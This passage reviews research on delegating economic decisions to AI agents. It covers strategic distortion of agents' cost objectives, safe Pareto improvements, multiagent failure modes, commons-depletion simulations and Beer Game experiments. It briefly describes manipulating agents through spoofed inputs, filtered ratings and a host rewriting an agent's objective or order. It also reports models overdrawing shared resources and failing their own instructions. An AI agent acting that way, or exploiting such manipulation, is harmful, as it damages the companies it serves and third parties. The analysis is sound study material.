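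The tactic can fail. The seller might pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. If the seller has also made a binding commitment to accept no less than $19,000, there will be no sale.

Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, applied the idea to companies and showed that those aiming to maximise profit don't necessarily earn the most. A newcomer to a monopolist's market would profit only if the monopolist didn't fight back. Once the newcomer has entered, the monopolist earns more by accommodating it, so a threat to fight is not credible if the monopolist cares only about profit. If its managers would fight anyway, perhaps because they care about market share, the newcomer stays out and the monopolist keeps its full profit.

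### Two sellers who discount their costs

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out what happens when every company can choose its delegate's objective. In their model, owners who care only about profit hire managers and decide how far to reward them for profit and how far for sales revenue. With a weight of α on profit and 1 − α on revenue, a manager maximises

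α × (revenue − cost) + (1 − α) × revenue = revenue − α × cost.

A manager with α = 0.8 therefore acts as if costs were 80 per cent of their true level. A company could give an AI agent the same objective by telling it to count only 80 per cent of costs.

Suppose two companies sell the same product. Each unit costs £30 to make, and the price in pounds is 60 minus the total number of units sold. Each company's agent chooses how many units to sell. If the first agent counts a unit cost of k₁ and the other agent sells q₂ units, the first maximises

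q₁ × (60 − q₁ − q₂ − k₁),

which is highest when q₁ = (60 − q₂ − k₁)/2. The second agent follows the same rule. Solving the two equations together gives

q₁ = (60 − 2k₁ + k₂)/3,

and the same formula with the subscripts swapped for q₂.

If both agents count the full £30, each sells 10 units at £40 and earns its company £100. If the first agent counts only 80 per cent of costs (k₁ = 24), it sells 14 units and its rival sells 8. The price falls to £38, which leaves a true margin of £8 per unit, so the first company earns £112 and the second £64. If both agents count only 80 per cent, each sells 12 units at £36 and earns its company £72.

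| Costs counted by first agent | Costs counted by second agent | Units sold | Price | First company earns | Second company earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 10 and 10 | £40 | £100 | £100 |
| 80% | All | 14 and 8 | £38 | £112 | £64 |
| All | 80% | 8 and 14 | £38 | £64 | £112 |
| 80% | 80% | 12 and 12 | £36 | £72 | £72 |

Each company earns more by distorting its agent's objective, whatever the other does. It earns £112 instead of £100 if the other agent's objective is undistorted, and £72 instead of £64 if it is distorted. But if both companies distort their agents' objectives, each earns £28 less than if neither does. The companies are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma over which objectives to give their agents. For these numbers, Fershtman and Judd's formula gives an equilibrium of exactly 80 per cent, so neither company could do better by switching to another percentage alone.

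Customers gain more than the companies lose. When the price falls from £40 to £36, consumer surplus (the difference between what customers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay) rises by £88, from £200 to £288. The companies' combined loss is £56.

A monopolist has no reason to distort its agent's objective because it has no rival to influence. The incentive is also weak when there are many sellers. With the same costs and demand, the equilibrium percentage is about 91 for ten sellers and 98 for fifty.

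There is little evidence here that companies deliberately give human managers an objective different from their own. Chopin (2000), in *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, tested a model of this kind against data on executive pay and did not confirm its predictions. Most of the firms rewarded their managers for increases in profit.

### When sellers compete on price

In the example, the distortion is profitable because the rival's agent responds to higher output by selling less. The result reverses when companies sell somewhat different products and compete on price, because when one company raises its price, the other gains by charging more too. Fershtman and Judd show that each owner then wants a less aggressive delegate, which treats costs as higher than they are. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that strategic incentives make companies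 behave more competitively when they choose quantities and more collusively when they choose prices.

Suppose each company's sales equal 48, minus its own price, plus half its rival's price, and each unit again costs £30. If both agents maximise profit, each company charges £52 and earns £484. If both agents count 110 per cent of costs, which is the equilibrium when each company chooses its agent's objective, each charges £54 and earns £504. If only one company distorts its agent's objective, it still earns slightly more, £486, while its rival earns £502. Both companies now benefit and customers pay more, much as they would under price-fixing, even though the companies have not made any agreement.

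### Secret objectives and second thoughts

A distorted objective raises a company's profit only if the rival responds to it. Suppose the first company in the quantity example secretly tells its agent to count only 80 per cent of costs. The rival's agent still sells 10 units, the best choice against an ordinary competitor. The first agent sells 13, the price falls to £37, and its company earns £91, which is £9 less than if it had left the objective unchanged.

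Suppose the company announces the distorted objective, and the rival's agent cuts its sales to 8 units. The company could then quietly tell its own agent to count full costs again, and that agent would sell 11 units and earn £121 instead of £112. A rival that foresees this has no reason to cut its sales. The distorted objective therefore works only if the rival can observe it and believes that the company won't change it.

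Fershtman and Judd thought these conditions reasonable for managers, because companies rarely change managers' contracts and competitors would eventually learn what those contracts reward. They also point out that strategic delegation depends on the agent having some discretion. If demand were certain, an owner could order its agent to sell exactly 10 units. The rival couldn't influence that agent, so the rival's best choice would also be 10, and both companies would earn £100. Owners who are uncertain about demand want their agents to respond to market conditions, which also lets rivals influence those agents.

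A rival doesn't need to see an agent's objective if the rival's own agent can respond to how that agent behaves. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) models software agents that play the same game repeatedly and adjust to past play. Each agent's learning rule makes it do about as well, on average, as the best fixed action would have done in hindsight. Each user privately reports their costs to their own agent.

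One of their examples is the two-seller market above in different units. In equilibrium, each user reports 80 per cent of the true cost, and profits fall by the same 28 per cent. Nobody discloses an objective, but each agent observes the other's higher output and sells less than it otherwise would. The users must still keep their false reports unchanged while the agents learn.

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so a bidder normally can't do better than bid its true value. But Kolumbus and Nisan found that when learning agents bid repeatedly in these auctions, users gain by misreporting their values to their own agents. In first-price auctions, where bidders normally have reason to bid below their true value, users prefer to tell their agents the truth.

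### Whether prompts and weights can serve as commitments

A prompt on its own meets neither condition. A counterparty can't see it, and the company can rewrite it in seconds. Even if the company shows the prompt to a rival, the rival can't tell whether the agent is using it or whether another instruction overrides it.

Model weights, the numbers set in training that determine a model's behaviour, are harder to change, but vendors of closed models keep them secret, and nobody can reliably read an objective from them. If a company says it uses a model with downloadable weights, a rival can test its own copy. The rival still has to trust that the company is running the same model with the prompt it disclosed and hasn't trained it further.

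Rules imposed by a vendor come closer to Schelling's hard-to-change instructions, because the customer can't remove them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) cites the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, which includes rules that neither developers nor users can override. But these rules are the same for every customer, so a company can't use them to commit its agent to its own objective, such as counting only 80 per cent of costs.

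Ao and Wu also discuss the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents. It requires each agent to provide an "Agent Card" describing its identity, provider, version, capabilities and security requirements. The card does not certify any limits on the agent's behaviour, so a rival can learn much more from it about who supplied the agent than about what the agent will do.

For now, months of orders and prices probably reveal more about an agent's objective than any document does, although that evidence would be noisy.

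Even a perfectly credible commitment can have drawbacks. In Ao and Wu's model, people choose between an unconstrained AI and a "moral" AI that can only cooperate, then play a prisoner's dilemma. Some are selfish, while others want to cooperate if they expect their partner to. These conditional cooperators can't recognise one another, so without AI they may all defect. A visible moral AI solves this problem by showing the other player that its user will cooperate.

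Selfish users can see the constraint too, and exploit it by defecting. If people with higher payoffs become more common over time, conditional cooperators become scarcer until nobody wants the moral AI. Letting users refuse to deal with anyone who has an unconstrained AI can prevent this. In one of the resulting equilibria, everyone adopts the moral AI and nobody is exploited, but others still favour selfish users. The results are purely theoretical, but they suggest a company that restricts its agent should keep the right to refuse a deal.

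### Instructing both agents to play a safer game

In the two-seller example, each company distorts its agent's objective at the other's expense. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) examines whether principals can instead change their delegates' objectives together, for their mutual benefit. The principals don't know how their delegates would play with their original objectives, and may disagree about it. Unlike much of principal-agent theory, the paper assumes that the delegates have no interests of their own that conflict with their principals'.

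A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the delegates' instructions that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off as if the delegates had played the real game. The following example is adapted from one in "Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing", in which two countries both want a desert with oil reserves. Suppose two companies dispute a patent. Each company's agent can claim the patent or yield it, with or without bringing lawyers.

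| Agents' choices | Payoffs if both bring lawyers | Payoffs if neither does |
|---|---|---|
| Both claim | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| First claims, second yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| First yields, second claims | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If only one company brings lawyers, it gains 5 and the other loses 5. Each company is therefore better off bringing lawyers, whatever the other does. If both agents also claim, the companies end up in a damaging court case.

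If the companies agreed that both would yield, a company that expects its agent to win the patent would be giving up a payoff of 2 for a payoff of 1. Instead, each company tells its agent to leave the lawyers behind and to treat a clash of claims as a payoff of −3, although the actual payoff without lawyers is 1. Each instruction takes effect only if the other company gives the same one.

The agents now see the same numbers as in the game with lawyers, so they should make the same choices. Whenever they would have gone to court, each company gets 1 instead of −3, and every other result stays the same. If each agent would have claimed a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each company's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. Whatever that probability is, the companies can be sure that neither will be worse off. The instruction works because each agent's objective contains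 the wrong payoff for a clash of claims.

The guarantee assumes that delegates never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formalises the second assumption by requiring that two games have corresponding outcomes if they differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs, and neither contains an action that is always worse. A language model might break this assumption by treating "claim without lawyers" as less serious than "claim with lawyers" even if its instructions gave both the same score.

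Newer proposals avoid misstating the payoffs. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies token games, in which each player chooses a symbolic move. For each combination of moves, the players commit beforehand to real actions and, in one version, to payments.

One example is based on the game of Chicken, where each player can dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and itself nothing, but it would never choose this. In the token game, however, the second player concedes when the first player's token is "dare" and its own is "swerve". The first player then pays it 3, so they end with 5 and 3.

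In the other combinations, every payoff also moves halfway towards 5. Each player loses 2 in a clash instead of 9, and no outcome becomes worse for either. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments made safe improvements considerably more common and larger than earlier methods did.

### Objections to safe Pareto improvements

The most practical objection is that a company may bargain harder if it knows that conflict will do little damage. In the patent dispute, a company that expected the agreement might choose a more aggressive agent beforehand. The Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, compares this to moral hazard. One remedy it considers is for each party to make the demands it would have made if the other had refused to take part. Checking this may require proving how an agent would have behaved in a situation that never arose,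 which is much harder than reading its instructions.

The companies may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. If one version prevents most of the first company's losses from conflict and another prevents most of the second's, they have a new bargaining problem.

Oesterheld has raised a further difficulty, which he calls a gap in the theoretical justification. The guarantee only compares the new instructions with telling the delegates to play the real game, so a company might still do better with a third instruction, such as ordering its agent always to claim and to bring lawyers.

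*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial answer based on renegotiation. Each party submits a program that follows whatever strategy the party would have used anyway. If the strategies lead to conflict, the programs propose less harmful outcomes and adopt one if their proposals match. Renegotiation improves on any starting strategy, so it works whether or not the parties intended to play the real game.

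The Center on Long-Term Risk says the results show that, under certain conditions, each party would choose to take part and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded completely. But the conditions include assumptions about how parties that refuse to renegotiate would behave. Each program must also be able to verify how the other would have responded to different commitments, which agents with private prompts can't currently do.

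A safe Pareto improvement also protects only the principals who take part. If the two sellers in the quantity example agreed to have their agents count full costs, their customers would pay more.

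## How other organisations' agents make a proxy fail

A proxy objective that a company has tested carefully can still fail once other companies' agents act on the same market, supplier or warehouse. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, sorts such failures into five classes: accidental steering, coordination failure, adversarial optimisation, input spoofing and filtering, and goal co-option. In all of them, an agent that could have done well does worse because of what other agents do.

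Manheim builds on four mechanisms that make a proxy fail for a single agent: regressional failure, causal failure, and the two kinds of extremal failure (model insufficiency and regime change). Adversarial Goodhart isn't among them because it needs a second party. He doesn't match each class to a mechanism, but his toy models usually suggest one.

### Harm that no agent could cause alone

In accidental steering, several agents together push a shared system into a state where their proxies no longer track their goals, though none could do so alone. This only requires that at least one agent doesn't anticipate the combined effect, and none of them has to be hostile or even selfish.

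In Manheim's threshold model, each agent measures only the amount it adds, while the goal depends on the total. With a threshold of 10, a simple version is

goal = total, if the total is 10 or less;
goal = −total, if the total is more than 10.

Suppose three retailers send goods through one haulier's depot. More truckloads let the haulier deliver more often, which helps every retailer, but the yard jams above ten truckloads a day in total. Each retailer's agent counts only its own truckloads and can send up to four a day.

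| Truckloads from each agent | Goal with one retailer | Goal with two | Goal with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | −12 |

Two agents sending four truckloads each produce a result of 8, but when a third does the same, the result is −12. Each agent's own measure rises at every step down the first column, including the last, where the goal falls by 21. A trial with two retailers would have suggested that more truckloads are always better. The regime changes, as it does when a single company fills its own warehouse, except that here no company can reach the threshold by itself.

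Any one of the three could fix this by sending two fewer truckloads, which would cut the total to 10 and raise the goal's value from −12 to 10. But its own measure would fall from 4 to 2, and it can't see what the others are sending.

### Two booksellers on Amazon

Manheim's best-known real case involves two pricing programs. Eisen describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how a member of his biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

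Eisen watched the page and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of a seller called bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

Both prices rose by about 27 per cent a day. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million in 52 days. The prices grew without limit because the product of the multipliers was greater than 1 and neither program checked its price against costs, demand or a ceiling. If the product had been less than 1, both prices would have fallen towards zero.

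Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and needed a margin to cover buying the book elsewhere. Against a rival whose price stayed at $100, profnath would have charged $99.83, bordeebook would have charged $127.06, and neither would have changed its price again. Instead, bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, probably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed it down to $134.97.

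Manheim mentions the case alongside his threshold model, but it looks more like a causal failure. There was no threshold, and each program used the other's price as information about the market when that price largely reflected its own. Neither program planned anything, so agents don't have to be sophisticated for their interaction to go wrong.

### Competing for the same capacity

A coordination failure occurs when agents clash even though their goals are potentially compatible. In Manheim's model, agents with limited funds bid for shares of a fixed resource, and the money they spend on bidding is no longer available for using the resource.

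Suppose two food companies share a packing plant, which divides its time in proportion to their bids. Each has £10,000 and spends whatever it doesn't bid on goods to pack. Let a company's output be its share of the plant's time multiplied by the thousands of pounds it has left. If both bid £1,000, each gets half the time and has an output of 4.5. If one company's agent raises its bid to £2,300, that company gets 70 per cent of the time and its output rises to 5.4. The other company's agent has the same incentive, and at least one of them can gain by changing its bid unless both bid about £3,333. At those bids, each company still has half the time, but its output is down to 3.3. If the goal is combined output, as in Manheim's model, it has fallen from 9 to 6.7.

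This is probably best described as a causal failure, because a higher bid brings more plant time only as long as the other company doesn't respond.

Agents can also clash when they have nothing to compete over. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked two copies of one model to collect eight balls without communicating. A ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it. With randomness in the models' output switched off, the pair never finished, even when the researchers labelled one agent Leader and the other Follower. Both agents chose the same ball, revised their choice in the same way and again chose the same ball.

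Asking each agent to predict the other helped only partly, because each was predicting a copy of itself. Across the full set of tasks, teams that did this succeeded 71.1 per cent of the time, compared with 99.6 per cent for teams whose agents worked out a division of labour from the scene and their public roles. Two companies that buy the same model could have the same difficulty, and they may not have agreed any roles beforehand.

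### When another party wants the proxy to fail

Manheim's other three classes involve an opponent. In adversarial optimisation, the opponent exploits gaps in the victim's model of how others can influence the outcome. In one toy model, the victim's estimates are right on average but noisier for some options than others, and the opponent knows which options have the noisier estimates.

A supplier can make regressional failure worse by offering services whose savings are hard to estimate. Suppose it offers ten services that would each save a buyer £100, and the buyer's agent picks the one with the highest estimated saving. If the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of £5, the highest estimate averages about £108. If the supplier instead offers only services for which the standard deviation is £50, the highest estimate averages about £177. The buyer might then pay £150 for a service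 that saves £100.

In another model, the opponent finds a part of the victim's measure that has no bearing on the victim's goal and ties it to the opponent's goal. If a buyer's agent gives credit for quick replies, a supplier can reply fastest about its most profitable products, and the agent's search will lead it to them. The mechanism is causal because the supplier has created a link between reply speed and profit that the agent's model lacks. Manheim also cites electricity markets where software sets output and prices by known criteria. An owner of power plants or transmission lines can time maintenance to move the price, as he says Enron legally did.

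Input spoofing and filtering means giving an agent false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hiding true evidence from it. Readers of Eisen's account suggested that someone could get a discount from pricing programs like the booksellers', for instance by advertising a nonexistent copy at a very low price and waiting for a program to undercut it.

Filtering can distort ratings even when every rating is honest. Suppose a supplier delivers late 20 times in 100 and persuades 15 of the affected customers to accept a refund and leave no rating. The record then contains 85 deliveries, 5 of them late, so the late rate appears to be about 6 per cent instead of 20. This failure is also causal, because the ratings now depend on the supplier's persuasion as well as its deliveries.

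In goal co-option, the opponent controls a system that the victim runs on or relies on. An online marketplace that hosts a company's buying agent could rewrite the agent's objective to favour sellers who pay commission, alter the data it receives, or replace its order after it has chosen. Altering the data can cause a causal failure. Replacing the order can harm the company without any of the four mechanisms, because the company receives the wrong goods even if the proxy tracks its goal perfectly and the agent chooses well.

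### Where the classes overlap

A case can belong to more than one of the five classes. Manheim uses overfishing across several regions to illustrate accidental steering, because each group sees only its local fish, but he also calls it a coordination failure. In momentum ignition, a trader sets off a price movement to draw others into buying or selling. Manheim classes this as adversarial optimisation when the trader makes real trades and as input spoofing when the trader places orders they intend to cancel, so a trader who does both fits both classes.

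For the two unintended classes, it may be more useful to ask whether information alone would prevent the harm. It would at the depot if the agents pursue the shared goal, because any agent that knew the total could hold back. It wouldn't at the packing plant, because each agent could know the other's bid exactly and still do better by bidding more than the modest amount that would suit both companies.

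Manheim groups unintended and hostile failures together because he attributes all of them to models that don't fully account for other agents. This doesn't fit every case of goal co-option, since an agent with a perfect model of its opponent could still be unable to stop the opponent replacing its order. The grouping is reasonable for explaining why proxies fail, but much less helpful for choosing remedies, because the two kinds of failure need different ones. Manheim observes that making an agent optimise less strongly, for example by choosing at random among its better options, can prevent accidental over-optimisation but doesn't protect the agent from an exploiter. Similarly, a daily limit at the depot keeps working because the retailers aren't trying to defeat it, whereas a rule against fake listings gives whoever posts them a reason to look for another trick.

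### Five agents and one lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on a fishery much like Manheim's. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. In each month of a 12-month run, the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Two other versions, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

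Each agent can take 10 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely. If each takes 12, the lake drops to 40 tons and recovers only to 80. If each takes 12 again the next month, it recovers only to 40, and taking 8 tons each then empties it. Each agent ends up with 32 tons instead of the 120 it could have caught over the year.

GPT-4o kept the resource going for the full year in 53.3 per cent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7 per cent, GPT-4 Turbo in 40.0 per cent, Qwen-110B in 20.0 per cent and GPT-4 in 6.7 per cent. The other eight models in the main comparison never did, and several exhausted it in the first month of every run.

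Survival time rose by an average of four months when each agent's memory included an added sentence about what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. This suggests that many agents took too much because they hadn't worked out the consequences, not because they knew them and preferred a quick gain. Among the more successful models, agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource by 22 per cent more than those that could. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent.

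### Newer models under scarcity

Those models are more than two years old, and later ones often do better when there is plenty to share. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) used a similar game with four agents and found that GPT-5 and o3 sustained the resource in all five of their runs. GPT-4o did too, so this game may be easier than GovSim.

Borah then changed the rules so that one agent moved last and could take everything left. GPT-5 now failed in every run, after 3.8 rounds on average. When the last agent to move had the same limit as the others, GPT-5 still succeeded every time. The unlimited access, rather than the order of play, therefore seems to have caused the failures. The owner of a marketplace or a data centre may have a similar privilege over the companies that use it.

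Scarcity can lead agents to overuse a shared resource even when they are equally capable. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of the same model a shared energy reserve and told each to keep its own electricity supply going. The agents couldn't communicate. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate. When demand was 10 or 20 per cent above that rate, all three overdrew the reserve and had less energy in later rounds.

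The researchers also calculated that purely self-interested optimisers would have sustained the reserve if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before. The agents therefore failed to carry out their own instructions as well as letting the group down, so the result is partly a control failure. Better cooperation would have helped, but so would more patience from each agent individually.

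Greater capability doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, where agents lost nothing by helping each other, o3 achieved 17 per cent of the best possible result, but the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 per cent. None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, so their behaviour under scarcity is unknown.

Competition between users may make matters worse. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for either selfish or public-spirited users, then simulated users who copied whichever combination of model and attitude earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total welfare was low. Willis and colleagues also cite a real example in which crawlers gathering training data for language models sent so much traffic to small code-hosting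 websites that some went down, leaving them unavailable to the crawlers' owners as well.

### Whether such failures are unavoidable

Manheim argues that failures between agents are in some senses unavoidable. Any agent, human or artificial, has to simplify, because even Go has more possible positions than the universe has atoms. A theorem by Conant and Ashby implies that an agent can't perfectly control a system more complex than the agent's model of that system. Other agents make a system much more complex. In poker, adding a third player multiplies the number of possible deals by roughly a thousand, even before counting bets and bluffs.

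Control will therefore be imperfect, but it need not fail badly. A model can leave out things that don't matter, and a safety margin can allow for some that do. If each retailer's agent at the depot were limited to three truckloads, the total could never exceed nine, even though no agent knew that the others existed. Manheim concludes, more mildly than in some of his earlier statements, that these failures are "mitigable or avoidable if anticipated".

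The premise does support the weaker claim that nobody can list every failure in advance. A limit of three each works for three retailers, but if a fourth joins, the total can reach 12 and the yard jams again. Somebody then has to count the participants, change the limit and enforce it, which a single company's agent cannot do through modelling alone.

### Ostrom's conditions

People have managed shared resources in this way for a long time. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin popularised the phrase "tragedy of the commons" for the ruin of such resources. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that communities can sustain shared resources under suitable institutions. As Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarise them, these institutions include monitoring, governance at several levels, and graduated sanctions (penalties that start small and grow with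 repeated violations). Another of Ostrom's principles is that the people bound by a rule take part in changing it.

At the depot, the haulier could count truckloads, charge a retailer a fee the first time it exceeded its limit and refuse its trucks after several violations. The retailers could vote on new limits whenever another company joined, and an outside body could settle disputes. Manheim cites Ostrom for the point that such coordination requires people to anticipate or notice the conflict and to have a reliable mechanism available. The booksellers apparently didn't notice the conflict until the price had passed $23 million.

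Reid and colleagues point out that an agent designed to respect a shared resource will quickly lose out to agents that aren't, so the limits have to come from the framework that all the companies share rather than from voluntary restraint. With suitable rules, competition can even promote cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation became more common when successful strategies spread among models that had arrangements such as contracts or mediators, whereas imitation spread selfishness in Willis and colleagues' simulation.

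Ostrom's evidence came from human communities, and agents may not build such institutions for themselves. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents in a version of GovSim write laws as short programs, vote on them and live under those that passed. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round to stay in the game. When the lake could easily feed all five, the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5 per cent without laws to 75.0 per cent with them. After correction for the number of comparisons, a difference that large could be due to chance. The effect also varied by model. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5's successes rose from none in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4's fell from three to one.

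When the lake could no longer feed everyone, laws raised the success rate only from zero to 2.5 per cent. Agents often proposed laws to remove members, which would have cut demand, but they voted down nearly all of those that named who would go. A starting reserve of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5 per cent, provided that the agents passed laws to share it out. All five agents survived in ten of the 40 runs with a reserve, but those ten runs came from only three of the eight models.

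## AI agents in simulated supply chains

The agents in those fisheries all drew on a common stock, whereas in a supply chain each company's orders are its supplier's demand. Business schools have used the Beer Game, a simulation from the 1960s, to teach how this goes wrong, and several research teams have now had AI agents play it.

### The Beer Game and the bullwhip effect

Four companies form a supply chain: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, the retailer orders from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory, which brews it. Each week, every player decides only how many cases to order or brew. A case in stock usually costs a company $0.50 a week, and a case it owes but can't yet ship costs $1. Orders take time to reach the supplier, and goods take time to come back. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue,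 2006), each journey takes two weeks, so a retailer waits at least four weeks for what it orders. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

The bullwhip effect is the tendency of orders to vary more the further a company is from the customer. The bullwhip ratio, which is the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand, measures it. In 1997, Hau Lee and two colleagues traced the effect to four ordinary business practices:

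- Companies treat a change in orders as a lasting change in demand and adjust their forecasts.
- They save up their needs and order in batches, for example to fill a truck.
- They buy ahead when prices are temporarily low.
- They ask for more than they need when a supplier is rationing scarce goods.

People also make a mistake unrelated to these practices. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, found that players take too little account of goods they have ordered but not yet received. He compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first hasn't arrived. Most players blamed outside events for the resulting swings, which their own orders had caused.

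Croson and Donohue tested whether the bullwhip effect would occur without the four practices. They fixed prices, gave the factory unlimited capacity, removed any reason to batch orders, and told 44 students that customers were equally likely to want any number of cases from 0 to 8. They also paid each player a bonus based on the whole chain's costs. The effect persisted. In a second experiment, every player could see every company's stock. Orders became steadier at the companies furthest from the customer, but players still neglected goods they had ordered but not yet received.

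### How one extra case becomes 81

A company can amplify a change in demand without making an obvious mistake. Suppose that orders reach the supplier at once, and that each company wants its stock and incoming deliveries to total twice the latest weekly order it received. Customers have bought 4 cases a week for months, so each company has 8 cases in stock or on order after placing its weekly order for 4. In week 2, customers start buying 5 cases a week.

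The retailer has 3 cases left and now wants 10 in stock, so it orders 7. Five replace the week's sales, and two raise its stock to suit the higher demand. The wholesaler can't tell that those two are a one-off, so it treats 7 as the new weekly rate and wants 14 in stock. It has 1 left, so it orders 13.

| Week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory brews |
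|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 13 | 31 | 85 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

When customers want one more case a week, the factory brews 81 more and then nothing until week 17. More cautious forecasts reduce this overreaction. If each company moved its forecast only halfway towards the latest order, the four figures for week 2 would be 6, 8, 12 and 20. Every company in this example also correctly counts the goods on their way, whereas a company that forgot them would order the same cases again.

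### Cheaper than students, but unreliable

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put a language-model agent in charge of each of the four companies and compared the results with those of more than 100 students playing in teams. Over 20 weeks, their best configuration's costs were 80 per cent lower than the average student team's. They name its model as Qwen-3 4B in the text but as Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in the detailed results, and both are very small.

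The student average is a poor benchmark because a few teams with very high spending raise it. The 11 teams included in the average of 3,207 spent between 696 and 8,785, with a median of 1,735. The researchers left out a twelfth team, which spent 208,920. The best AI configuration spent 652, which is 62 per cent less than the median team and 6 per cent less than the best team. GPT-5 mini without any help spent 2,142, a third less than the average but more than the median.

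The agents were also inconsistent. Over 30 runs of a 25-week game with the same demand, prompts and settings, GPT-5 mini's supply chain cost 3,927 on average and 8,644 in the worst run. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 4,026 and 8,912.

Long and colleagues call the growth of this inconsistency "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a company's orders vary from week to week within one game, while agent bullwhip concerns how much its orders for the same week vary across repeated games. In week 15, for instance, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The spread also grew over the weeks. An agent that orders a few extra cases early on has different stock the next week, so it and its supplier face different decisions.

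To separate the agents' contribution from that of customers, the researchers split the variance of an order in two:

variance of an order = variance caused by demand + variance caused by the agents' own decisions.

"Decision bullwhip" is the growth along the chain of the variation in orders that isn't caused by changes in customer demand. The researchers isolated it by fixing customer demand at 4 cases every week. Orders still varied between runs, and the variation increased towards the factory.

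A simplified model shows how fast this can happen. Let each company aim for θ times its forecast in stock or on order, and let λ be the fraction by which it moves its forecast towards the latest order. Each step up the chain then multiplies the variance by at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

In the cautious version of the example above, θ is 2 and λ is ½, so Γ is about 4.3. If the retailer's agent makes random errors in its stock target with a variance of 1, these errors add 2 to the variance of its own orders and at least 163 to the variance of the factory's. The model allows negative orders, which real companies can't place, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

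### Votes, caps, shared data and training

A common remedy for an erratic model is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order, and the runs differed as much as before. They conclude that the AI models lack a stable ordering policy and make systematic errors, such as overreacting to a backlog. Voting can't remove an error that most of the answers share, but such an error would also make the runs alike, so it can't fully explain the result. In their model of the chain, the runs still differ because voting leaves some variation in each decision, which the chain then amplifies.

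A spending cap worked better. It limited each agent's total spending to twice total customer demand, which stopped an agent that had run out of stock from placing an enormous order. In the 20-week game, it reduced costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers could set the cap well because they knew what customers would buy. A company would have to estimate demand, and a cap set too low would block a justified order when demand rose.

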